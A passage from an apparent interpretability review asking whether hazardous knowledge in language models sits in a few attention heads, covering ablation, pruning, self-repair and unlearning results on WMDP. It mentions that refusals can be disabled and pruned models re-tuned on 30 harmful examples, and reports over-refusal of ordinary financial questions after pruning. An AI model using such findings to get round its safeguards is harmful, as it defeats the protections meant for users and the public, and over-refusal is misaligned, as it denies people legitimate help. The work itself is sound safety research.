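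The results therefore give strong evidence about where refusal happens, but weaker evidence that harmful knowledge lies elsewhere. The weaker conclusion still fits what is known about jailbreaks. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, attribute the success of jailbreaks to harmful knowledge that existing defences have not fully deleted. If refusal and knowledge depended on the same heads, bypassing refusal would tend to damage the answer as well.

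The diagram of ALMPU in Tian and Zhou's paper labels the chosen heads "safety heads", the usual name for refusal heads. Some of them might be refusal heads, but the score can't show this because the scientific papers used for scoring contain neither harmful requests nor refusals. A reader who takes the label literally could wrongly count Zhou and colleagues' results as support for the bottleneck-head hypothesis.

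### The weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, studied the harmful answers themselves. They worked with individual weights, which are much smaller units than heads, and set selected ones to zero. This is called pruning. To choose the weights, they collected a model's own answers to 412 harmful requests, with its refusals disabled, and estimated how much worse the model would predict those answers without each weight. If $L$ is the loss on the answers, then setting a weight $W_{ij}$ to zero changes it by approximately

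$$\Delta L \approx -\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

This is the same kind of calculation as a sensitivity score for heads, but it improves on ALMPU's in two ways. Orgad and colleagues keep the score's sign, so they select only weights that help produce the harmful answers. They also repeat the calculation on ordinary instructions and exclude any weight that is important for those.

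The remaining set is about 0.0005% of the model's weights. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is roughly 40,000 weights, while a single attention head has about a million. Even with their refusals disabled, pruned models often produced repetition or evasive text instead of harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, pruning could lower a harmfulness score by 82% to 95% while lowering trivia scores by no more than five percentage points. The requests in those tests came from the same collection as those used to choose the weights. On a separate set of 150 requests, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35.

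Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. In the first, the researchers pruned random weights of similar size, matching the number of selected weights in each matrix. This had essentially no effect on harmful answers or general ability. In the second, they kept the selected weights and pruned the next ones in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the selected weights did. The difference was modest in Llama and much larger in the Qwen models. The ranking is therefore informative, but the selected weights are not sharply distinct from the rest.

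### Knowledge, or the ability to write it down?

Several results suggest that these weights don't hold hazardous facts. When Orgad and colleagues chose weights using only requests about malware, pruning them also reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. Facts about malware don't help a model write hate speech, so the weights must do something common to these kinds of text.

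The effect also depends on safety training. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, pruning lowered harmfulness by only 12% for the same loss of trivia accuracy. The effect grew during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. When pruning was allowed to lower accuracy by up to ten points, it reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after the model had trained on example responses, and by 94.1% after a further stage in which the model learned to prefer better responses to worse ones. Models acquire most of their facts before either stage, so if pruning worked by removing a store of hazardous facts, it shouldn't become so much more effective between them.

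The researchers also tried to prune factual knowledge by the same method, using trivia questions, but they couldn't isolate it. As factual accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. Hazardous facts might be easier to separate than general ones, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that a small set of weights holds them.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning also damaged models' understanding of harm by asking the models to identify harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. The table gives results before and after pruning, with refusal bypassed for everything except the trivia questions.

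| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to produce harmful content is separate from its ability to recognise and explain it. The two do differ, but the separation is incomplete, since the pruned Llama misclassified nearly a third of harmless requests. The explanations are also a poor test of hazardous knowledge, because a model can explain why nerve agents are dangerous even if it has no information about how to make one.

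Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the knowledge survived. After training on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models largely regained the ability to write harmful answers. Thirty examples can't teach a model all the information it needs to answer requests on many different subjects, so much of that information must still have been in the models. But some answers had the right format, with numbered steps and relevant vocabulary, and no usable detail. This could mean that the training had not fully restored the ability to write harmful answers, or that pruning had also removed some knowledge.

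The pruning seems to have removed mainly the model's ability to turn knowledge into a harmful answer. This goes beyond making the model refuse, because a model that was only refusing would do so in clear sentences instead of repeating a single letter. The pruning still falls far short of unlearning, and Orgad and colleagues say they did not aim to erase knowledge.

Pruning also affected harmless requests on sensitive subjects. On ordinary questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten of these questions at length, but they often apologised first. The 14-billion-parameter version went from never apologising to doing so in 73% of cases. The selected weights therefore seem tied to subjects the model has learned to treat with caution, whether or not a request is dangerous.

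### Refusal is narrow, harmful writing is not

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether either behaviour has a bottleneck in the sequence of layers. They took the set of weights that matter for a behaviour, pruned only those within a run of consecutive layers, and looked for the shortest run for which this had about the same effect as pruning the whole set. They counted a behaviour as localised if that run contained a quarter of the model's layers or fewer.

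Refusal easily met this standard in all three models, where five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the total, were enough. Harmful writing did not meet it in any of them, since Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers and even half the layers were not enough in the Qwen models. The best run of eight layers in Llama lowered the harmfulness score only from 0.67, in the unpruned model, to 0.61.

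This seems to conflict with Tian and Zhou's claim that the processing of harmful knowledge is localised in layers 5 to 9 of Zephyr-7B, which also has 32 layers. However, the two studies used different models, and writing a harmful answer is a different task from predicting a scientific paper. A small set of heads could also fail Orgad and colleagues' test if the heads were scattered over many layers.

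Their results can't rule out that possibility, because they pruned weights in both the attention heads and the MLP layers and didn't report how the selected weights were divided between the two, or among individual heads. They found almost no overlap between the weights selected for refusal and those selected for harmful writing, but this doesn't prove that different heads are involved, since a single head could contain weights from both sets.

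## How can one test whether a head carries harmful knowledge?

If the bottleneck-head hypothesis is correct, removing a few specific heads should make a model lose hazardous facts but keep harmless facts that are just as obscure. A researcher can switch off any head and test the model on multiple-choice questions, but the model may score poorly only because it can no longer pick the right letter, or score well because other components have made up for the missing head.

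### Watching a head at work

Observing a head without changing anything gives the weakest evidence. A researcher might find that a head puts most of its attention on the name of a pathogen, or that it writes an unusually long vector on hazardous text. Either finding makes the head a candidate, but its output may have no effect on the model's answer.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, checked how well attention predicts importance. They studied Laya, a small model that answers questions by choosing between options, each with a name and a description. Laya often chooses based on the name even when the description contradicts it. In a fine-tuned version, this happened in 67% of test cases. The rate fell to 16% when the researchers stopped the model from attending to the names in four of its 28 layers.

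Attention on the names was a good predictor of which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but not of which individual heads did (0.01), so choosing heads by their attention would have been no better than choosing at random. The result may not carry over to chat models, because the questions were synthetic and Laya processes its whole input at once instead of predicting the next token.

Probes are slightly more informative. If a simple classifier can tell hazardous from harmless text using only one head's output, that output contains something related to the difference. But the model may not use it, and a head that only copies the names of viruses would also pass this test. In Laya, probes could identify an option's name at the first layer, long before the layers where blocking attention had its effect. Khan and colleagues erased a direction that a probe had found, and the model's choices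 didn't change. This result is hard to interpret because the erasure was a weaker edit than a random one.

### Turning a head down is not removing it

Tian and Zhou calculate their score by rescaling the heads' outputs. This is an intervention, so the score is better evidence than observation alone. We can treat the score as a measure of how much the model depends on a head only if we assume that the effect of rescaling the head predicts the effect of removing it.

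Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that the effect of removing a head is a poor predictor of the effect of scaling it. They removed selected heads by setting their outputs to zero, and compared the results with multiplying the outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2.0. Scaling had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads whose removal clearly changed the model's behaviour.

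For example, suppose the right answer's logit is 3 points above the runner-up's, and one head contributes 4 points to that lead. Halving the head's output cuts the lead to 1 point, so the model still gives the right answer. Removing the head puts the right answer 1 point behind, so the model's answer changes.

ALMPU's scaling factors start close to zero and its L1 penalty discourages large ones, so its scores reflect how the model behaves near its normal state, which may differ greatly from how it behaves without the head. The comparison with Gautam and colleagues isn't exact, because they scaled each head's whole output by one number, while ALMPU learns a separate factor for each coordinate and can also change the output's direction. Their result doesn't show that ALMPU's ranking is wrong, but testing the ranking would require removing the top-ranked heads.

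### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation directly tests whether a model needs a head, but the result depends on whether the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros (zero ablation), an average (mean ablation) or the head's output on another text (resample ablation).

Zero seems the most neutral value, but it often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked models whether statements were true or false, and changed the values of single neurons and similar small units. They put every replacement value $v$ on one scale:

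$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the unit's value on a matched statement of the opposite kind minus its value on the current statement, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two values. At $\lambda = 1$ the unit is unchanged, at $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value on the opposite statement.

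Suppose a unit has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, would remove the information. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -2$ on the true statement, which pushes the model towards "false" twice as hard as a real false statement would. On the false statement it gives $\lambda = 2$, which strengthens the correct signal. The same calculation applies to each coordinate of a head's output. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, but it can be far off for a particular pair of statements.

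Zero ablation also interferes with normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. If an ablation shortens the stream, normalisation enlarges everything that remains, including the other components' support for the right answer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation shortened the stream on all of those tokens, mean ablation on 99% and resample ablation on 91%. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

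The replacement also determines what the experiment tests. If a researcher substitutes a head's average output over all the WMDP biology questions, the model loses the head's information about the specific question but keeps what the head writes on all of them, such as a general signal that the subject is biology. Substituting the head's output on a recipe removes both. The best replacement for testing whether a head carries particular hazardous facts is its output on another hazardous question with the same wording and format. Results from a single replacement are noisy, so the researcher should average over several.

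### When other components make up for the loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that language models can partly compensate for an ablation. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score.

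Rushing and Nanda showed that self-repair also follows the removal of single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning its own contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later components have repaired 0.3.

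The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for 30% of the repair. Ahmad and colleagues put the share at no more than 4.5%, using a different task and smaller units.

Self-repair can make a whole group of important heads look dispensable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Removing all three reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

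To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove a known set of heads $\mathcal{S}$ and measure how much more each remaining head $u$ then matters:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the resulting change in the model's predictions. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model managed 67%. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless head in every measurement of single heads on the intact model.

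Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components which seem to compensate are not dormant, but were already suppressing the answer in the intact model, and that ablation only weakens what they were responding to. When they gradually varied a unit's value, most later units responded roughly in proportion, with no sudden switch. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test. This evidence comes mostly from one true-or-false task. The practical problem is the same under either explanation, because the answer partly survives the ablation.

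If other components fully make up for a missing head through self-repair, that head isn't a bottleneck, and a finding of no drop in performance is correct. But a search that removes heads one at a time would miss every head in a group whose members can replace one another. Self-repair can also change as a researcher removes more heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that the net backup response in Pythia-410M grew as the first ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one.

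### From carrying a fact to storing it

Activation patching can show what a head contributes to an answer, whereas ablation shows only that the answer depends on the head. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and saves one head's output at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence about the Colosseum, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If "France" becomes more likely, the head's output carries information about the Eiffel Tower's country. If "Italy" only becomes less likely, the head may have a more general role.

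For hazardous knowledge, the two prompts would be questions about the same property of different pathogens. Success would show that the head carries information about that property to the position where the model writes its answer, but the information could still have come from an MLP layer.

Testing whether heads store knowledge requires changing their weights. The researcher would edit only the output matrices of the suspected heads until the model lost a set of facts, then train the edited model on half of those facts and test it on the other half. If the model recovers facts that weren't in the training text, they must have remained outside the edited weights. If it doesn't, the heads' weights probably held them. The researcher would also need to make an equally large edit to other heads in the same layers as a control, because an edit can do so much general damage that a little training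 can't repair it.

### Losing the letter and keeping the fact

WMDP's multiple-choice format is a serious problem for any search for bottleneck heads, because to score a point a model must both work out which option is correct and produce its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the second step in Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, using six MMLU subjects. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. An earlier head moves the information they need from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt.

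In Chinchilla, just 32 of 5,120 heads and 13 of 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct support for the right letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) likewise attributes the choice of answer symbol to a small set of specialised components. The bottleneck-head hypothesis predicts the same pattern for hazardous facts. A researcher who ranked heads by their effect on WMDP scores could therefore easily find the heads that select the answer letter, remove them, see accuracy fall to 25%, and mistakenly conclude that the model had lost its knowledge of bioweapons.

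Some models lack this ability. Lieberum and colleagues found that a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters got 26% on MMLU when scored by the letter it chose, but 32% when scored by which option's text it gave the highest probability. The model also failed a test that only required matching a given word to its letter. Guessing would get 25% on MMLU, so the letter score reflected almost none of the model's modest knowledge.

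To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can have the model write answers in its own words and ask it matched questions about harmless biology in both formats. The invented scores below show how the results would differ under each explanation.

| Test | Intact model | Letter heads removed | Hazardous facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choose a letter | 64% | 26% | 26% |
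| Hazardous biology, write the answer | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Ordinary biology, choose a letter | 66% | 27% | 64% |
| Ordinary biology, write the answer | 42% | 41% | 40% |

The second and third rows can separate them, but the first and last can't. Written answers take more work because someone has to mark them and rewrite questions that ask which of four statements is true. Scoring the text of each option, as Lieberum and colleagues did, is an easier substitute, but a model may prefer an option because of its wording. The large Chinchilla model scored 65% by text and 68% by letter.

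Patching offers another check. A researcher can ask the same question twice with the options reordered, so that the right answer is A the first time and C the second, and then insert a head's output from the first run into the second. A head that carries only the answer's letter will push the model towards A, which is now wrong. A head that carries the fact will still support the correct option's content, so the model should choose C.

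### A test on 1,024 heads

Consider how this would work in Zephyr-7B, which scores about 64% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The obvious approach is to remove each of its 1,024 heads in turn and see which removal lowers the score most. But a score near 64% on that many questions has a standard error of 1.3 points. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so

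$$3.25 \times 1.3 \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

Even if no head mattered, the "most important" one would therefore appear to lower the model's score by about 4 points, and the top 20 by about 3 points each. Those 20 drops add up to over 60 points, but the model scores only 39 points above guessing to begin with.

This calculation treats the scores as independent, which overstates the noise. The intact and ablated models answer the same questions, and most of their answers will agree. If $b$ questions change from right to wrong and $c$ change from wrong to right, out of $n$, the standard error of the drop is

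$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

On half of the questions, or about 637, removing a head with no real effect might change 13 results at random. The standard error is then about 0.6 points, and the largest of 1,024 chance drops is about 1.8. Without pairing, it would be about 6. Pairing makes the search more precise, but the top heads will still look more important than they are, so the researcher needs fresh questions to measure their effect. A sound test would have four steps:

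1. Split the hazardous questions into halves, keeping questions based on the same scientific paper together. Match each half with ordinary biology questions of the same format and difficulty, about facts that are equally obscure.
2. On the first half, remove each head in turn. Rank the heads by the drop on hazardous questions minus the drop on ordinary ones. Remove the top head, rank the rest again to catch any backups, and continue until there are 20.
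3. On the second half, remove all 20 together and measure the same difference, using written answers as well as letters.
4. Repeat the third step with 99 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set.

The random sets are needed because removing any 20 heads does some harm, especially in early layers. If the chosen set has a larger effect than all 99 random sets, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 100. For an even stricter control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and in how much they disturbed the model. Removing those sets did not reveal the backup heads, so the researchers' result did not come from disturbance alone.

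Suppose the second half gives these invented results:

| Heads removed | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | Extra drop on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 66% | – |
| 20 chosen heads | 44% | 62% | 16 points |
| 20 random heads, average | 61% | 63% | 0 points |

With plausible numbers of changed answers, the standard error of the 16-point difference would be a little over 2 points, so the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If the written answers showed the same pattern, this would be strong evidence that 2% of the heads matter much more for hazardous biology than for ordinary biology. But the model would still score 19 points above guessing, about half its original margin. Much of the hazardous content would therefore be reaching the output without passing through the 20 heads, so they would not be a strict bottleneck.

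Khan and colleagues used a similar split in their study of Laya. They chose layers using two types of question and tested them on two other types. On the test questions, blocking attention to the names in those layers reduced the error rate they were studying from 75% to 19%. The effect was confined to a few layers but not concentrated in a few heads. Removing any one head changed the rate by at most 9 percentage points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. A similar result for hazardous biology would support localisation by layer and count against bottleneck heads.

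### Results for and against each version of the claim

Each of the four claims that the hypothesis could be making calls for different evidence.

| Claim | Would confirm it | Would weaken it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | A few heads produce most of the output on hazardous text, after correction for layer, but not on matched harmless text | The same heads dominate on harmless text | The top 20 heads have little more than 2% of the total |
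| Sensitivity | Small changes to these heads affect hazardous predictions far more than harmless ones | The changes affect both about equally | Random heads in the same layers have as much effect |
| Necessity | Written hazardous answers fail without these heads, while ordinary biology survives | Performance falls only partway, or only in the letter format | Removing the heads does no more harm than removing random sets |
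| Storage | Editing only these heads' weights removes the facts, and retraining on some facts doesn't restore the others | Equal edits to other heads work nearly as well | Facts missing from the retraining text quickly return |

Researchers should decide before the experiment how many heads count as "a few" and how large a drop they expect. Otherwise, if a test of 20 heads fails, they can still claim that 100 heads form a bottleneck, and if a test of 100 fails, they can claim that 300 do. Khan and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong, including where in the model the important layers would be.

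## Can a single head, or a handful, carry hazardous content?

Some skills depend on very few heads. Bair and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model with 1,024 heads, removing two heads cuts the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems by nearly half, and removing one stops most of its swearing. Their work is the strongest evidence that anything like a bottleneck head exists. But when they ran the same kind of search on WMDP's biology questions, removing the five best candidates lowered the score by only half a point.

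### Finding five heads with a hundred tests

Removing heads one at a time is slow. In a model with 1,024 heads, finding five this way takes about 5,000 tests if the researcher repeats the search after each removal. Bair and colleagues needed as few as 100. They used compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing that recovers a signal from a small number of measurements when most of the signal is zero. Their procedure has four steps:

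1. Draw up random lists of heads, with each head on about the same number of lists. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B there were 100 lists, each with about 20 heads, so each head was on about two.
2. Zero the outputs of all the heads on one list, test the model on 100 problems, and record its accuracy. Do this for every list.
3. Estimate each head's separate effect by regression, and take the five heads that lower accuracy most.
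4. Remove those five together and run the full test, along with tests of unrelated abilities.

For the regression, let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the accuracy in run $i$, out of $M$ runs. The regression finds the baseline $\beta_0$ and the effects $x_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j}\Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

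A hundred results can't determine 1,024 effects on their own, because many combinations of effects would fit them equally well. The penalty on the right narrows the choice by favouring combinations in which most effects are zero. If only $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects roughly add up, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$. For five heads among 1,024, that expression is about 27.

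The regression therefore assumes that few heads matter, much as the L1 penalty in ALMPU does, so a short list of heads from it is not evidence of concentration. The evidence comes from the fourth step, where the researchers remove the heads and see what the model can no longer do. Removing the five chosen heads lowered the mathematics score by 41 points, compared with an average of 6 for five random heads. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with an average instead of zero still lowered the score by 36 points, so the result doesn't depend on the artificial choice of zero.

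### Mathematics, code and profanity

The table gives scores before and after removing five heads, averaged over three searches. The first two columns show the percentage of problems solved, and the last shows the number of swear words as a percentage of the original number.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33 → 10 | 32 → 25 | 100 → 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66 → 25 | 46 → 36 | 100 → 64 |
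| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 → 38 | 58 → 47 | 100 → 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 → 32 | 54 → 5 | 100 → 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 → 22 | 38 → 3 | 100 → 39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46 → 23 | 36 → 0 | 100 → 67 |

The average score on four general tests fell by no more than 3.7 points in any of these cases. The heads also seem to support the skill beyond the test used to find them. Removing the heads that Bair and colleagues identified using word problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on plain arithmetic by 60 points.

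The model's performance in mathematics depends mostly on two heads, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 (counting from zero). Every search method the researchers tried on this model returned both. An earlier study of arithmetic, which they cite, found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The heads probably bring the numbers to the position where the model uses them. Tian and Zhou imagine the same role for bottleneck heads, except that the numbers are in the prompt, while a hazardous fact has to come from the model's weights.

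Intervening on just the top head for profanity cut the number of swear words by 82%, but this does not show that the head stores those words.

The count comes from the model's answers to 12 prompts, six of which the researchers had also used in the search. It would also fall if the model still had the words but refused to write them or masked them with asterisks. Like a refusal head, this head may affect which of the words it has the model outputs.

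Bair and colleagues report that larger models concentrate their skills more, but their figures show no steady trend. In the Llama models, the five heads account for 69% of the mathematics score at 1 billion parameters, 62% at 3 billion and 52% at 8 billion. In the Qwen models, the largest loss in mathematics is at 7 billion parameters, and the code score collapses at every size.

The search by Bair and colleagues also found what they call universal heads, which many tasks need. These are in the first two layers, and the researchers removed them from the lists above. Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B solves almost no problems in mathematics or code, and often repeats one sentence. Its score on WMDP's biology questions drops from 72.5% to 25.1%, which is chance. The WMDP drop alone doesn't show that this head is a bottleneck for bioweapons knowledge, because the model loses nearly everything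 else too.

These results are only limited evidence about hazardous facts, because Bair and colleagues define the skills they study as not depending on factual knowledge or memorisation alone. The heads are also necessary but not sufficient for these skills.

### The same search on WMDP

WMDP is outside that definition, but Bair and colleagues tested it anyway. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry, and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. The drop is about six questions out of 1,273 in biology and 13 out of 408 in chemistry. Removing the five biology heads lowered the average on the general tests by 1.0 point, more than it lowered the biology score. No search method produced a large drop.

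The methods also disagreed about which heads matter for biology, though they all found the same two for mathematics. The five biology heads found by the main version of compressed sensing did not overlap with the five found by any of the other three methods. If a few heads dominated, different methods should find them, so this disagreement is further evidence that no single head stands out for biology.

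In the smaller Llama models, by contrast, removing one head in the first layer brings every WMDP score down to chance. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the removal.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 → 23.4 | 56.5 → 26.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 → 24.8 | 43.6 → 26.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 → 25.6 | 36.4 → 22.4 |
| MMLU | 60.4 → 23.7 | 45.9 → 24.6 |
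| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 46.4 → 46.8 | 38.1 → 38.0 |
| Mathematics | 65.7 → 64.4 | 32.9 → 34.0 |

This is a true single-head bottleneck, but not for hazardous knowledge, since MMLU collapses as well. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles the question format, and the ARC scores support this. ARC also consists of multiple-choice science questions, so a model that had lost its scientific knowledge should do worse on it as well as on MMLU and WMDP. But the standard test software by default scores ARC on the text of each option, and MMLU and WMDP on the letter.

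The head's position in the first layer supports the same conclusion. A head there receives only the embeddings of individual tokens, before any MLP layer has processed them, so it can't determine which of four statements about a virus is correct. But it could mark which tokens belong to which option, and later layers might depend on that.

Bair and colleagues suggest that heads for specific kinds of knowledge may appear only in larger models. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model offer little support for this so far. But the team tested no larger model on WMDP and reports removing at most five heads, so a group of 20 or 50 could still matter.

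### A head that attends to rare words

An older result is better evidence for a link between one head and memorised content. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) studied how GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, reproduces paragraphs from its training data. Rare tokens were important for this, so the researchers looked for heads that attend to them. They ranked each paragraph's tokens from rarest to most common and summed each head's attention to each rank as the model began its continuation. Head 2 in layer 1 had the strongest association with rare tokens.

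The researchers suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. If so, the head supplies the search terms, and the text itself is stored elsewhere. This lookup is still a hypothesis, since the attention measurement shows only a correlation.

Papers on dangerous pathogens are full of rare tokens, such as the names of strains, genes and reagents. A head of this kind would probably be very active on ALMPU's forget set and could be important for predicting that text, but it would be just as active on a paper about orchids. This is a plausible explanation for some of the high scores that Tian and Zhou found in early layers.

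### Testing whether a head is selective

Newer work includes that kind of comparison, though for a simpler task. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five chat models a short record with a website's name and its IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. They then asked for one or the other. For each head $h$, they measured $\Delta(h)$, the fall in the log-probability of the first token of the right answer when they zeroed the head. They did the same for three control questions. One asked for the website's category, one asked what "IP" stands for, and one was a sum with no record in the prompt. A head's selectivity is

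$$\mathrm{Sel}(h) = \Delta_{\text{network}}(h) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\Delta_{\text{category}}(h) + \Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}(h) + \Delta_{\text{sum}}(h)\big)$$

A universal head would have a large $\Delta$ on all four questions, so its selectivity would be low. The researchers kept only heads with positive selectivity. This threshold is lenient because a head with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. They also patched outputs between prompts to check that each head both supports the answer and can introduce it where the question doesn't call for it. They then discarded heads whose output responded to networking vocabulary alone. Between one and nine heads per model remained, with only one of 1,152 in Qwen3-8B.

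A simple classifier using only the surviving heads' outputs was 99.5% to 100% accurate at detecting whether a model was retrieving network information. The outputs therefore contain a clear signal, but the models may not retrieve the information through those heads alone. Showing that they do would require testing the heads with everything else removed, or finding that retrieval fails completely without them.

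The filter made no visible difference to that accuracy, but it mattered on a harder check. Before filtering, the classifier raised a false alarm on every retrieval question that came without a record. Filtering eliminated these false alarms in the three Qwen models but none of them in the two Gemma models. Even heads that pass a selectivity test can therefore be responding to a question's wording. A study of hazardous knowledge would face the same risk with phrases such as "increase transmissibility".

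Kadir and colleagues also ran a second search, which built up a group of heads by removing them together. It returned mostly different heads, and removing them did about as much damage, so neither list contains all of the important heads. The two groups aren't necessarily backups for each other, since each could be needed at a different stage of the same process.

The task tests copying from the prompt and requires no stored knowledge. It is closest to the WMDP cybersecurity questions that require reading network traffic, and is much weaker evidence about how models recall the properties of a virus.

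### Unlearning with a tenth of the modules

Some unlearning methods that select attention heads have been tested on WMDP. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAPE-Unlearn, which restricts an existing unlearning method to a chosen tenth of a model's modules. A module is either an attention head or a "filter", which is one MLP neuron with its weights.

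To choose the modules, MAPE-Unlearn attaches a multiplier $m_i$ to the output of each one, with a normal value of 1, and calculates how the loss $\ell$ responds to changes in it. For the methods that the researchers used on WMDP, the score of module $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_r}\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_f|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_f}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial m_i}\right)^2$$

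where $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the retain set and $\mathcal{D}_f$ the forget set. The second term is large for modules that strongly affect predictions on hazardous text. A further step adjusts the choice within each layer to allow for interactions between modules. The table compares this with updating all of Zephyr-7B's weights, using three unlearning methods. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, and negative preference optimisation is a gentler variant that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers.

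| Method | Weights updated | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7 | 44.5 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 26.8 | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| Gradient ascent | Chosen tenth | 27.3 | 31.9 | 41.5 |
| Gradient difference | All | 33.7 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| Gradient difference | Chosen tenth | 32.4 | 36.3 | 45.6 |
| Negative preference | All | 45.4 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| Negative preference | Chosen tenth | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.3 |

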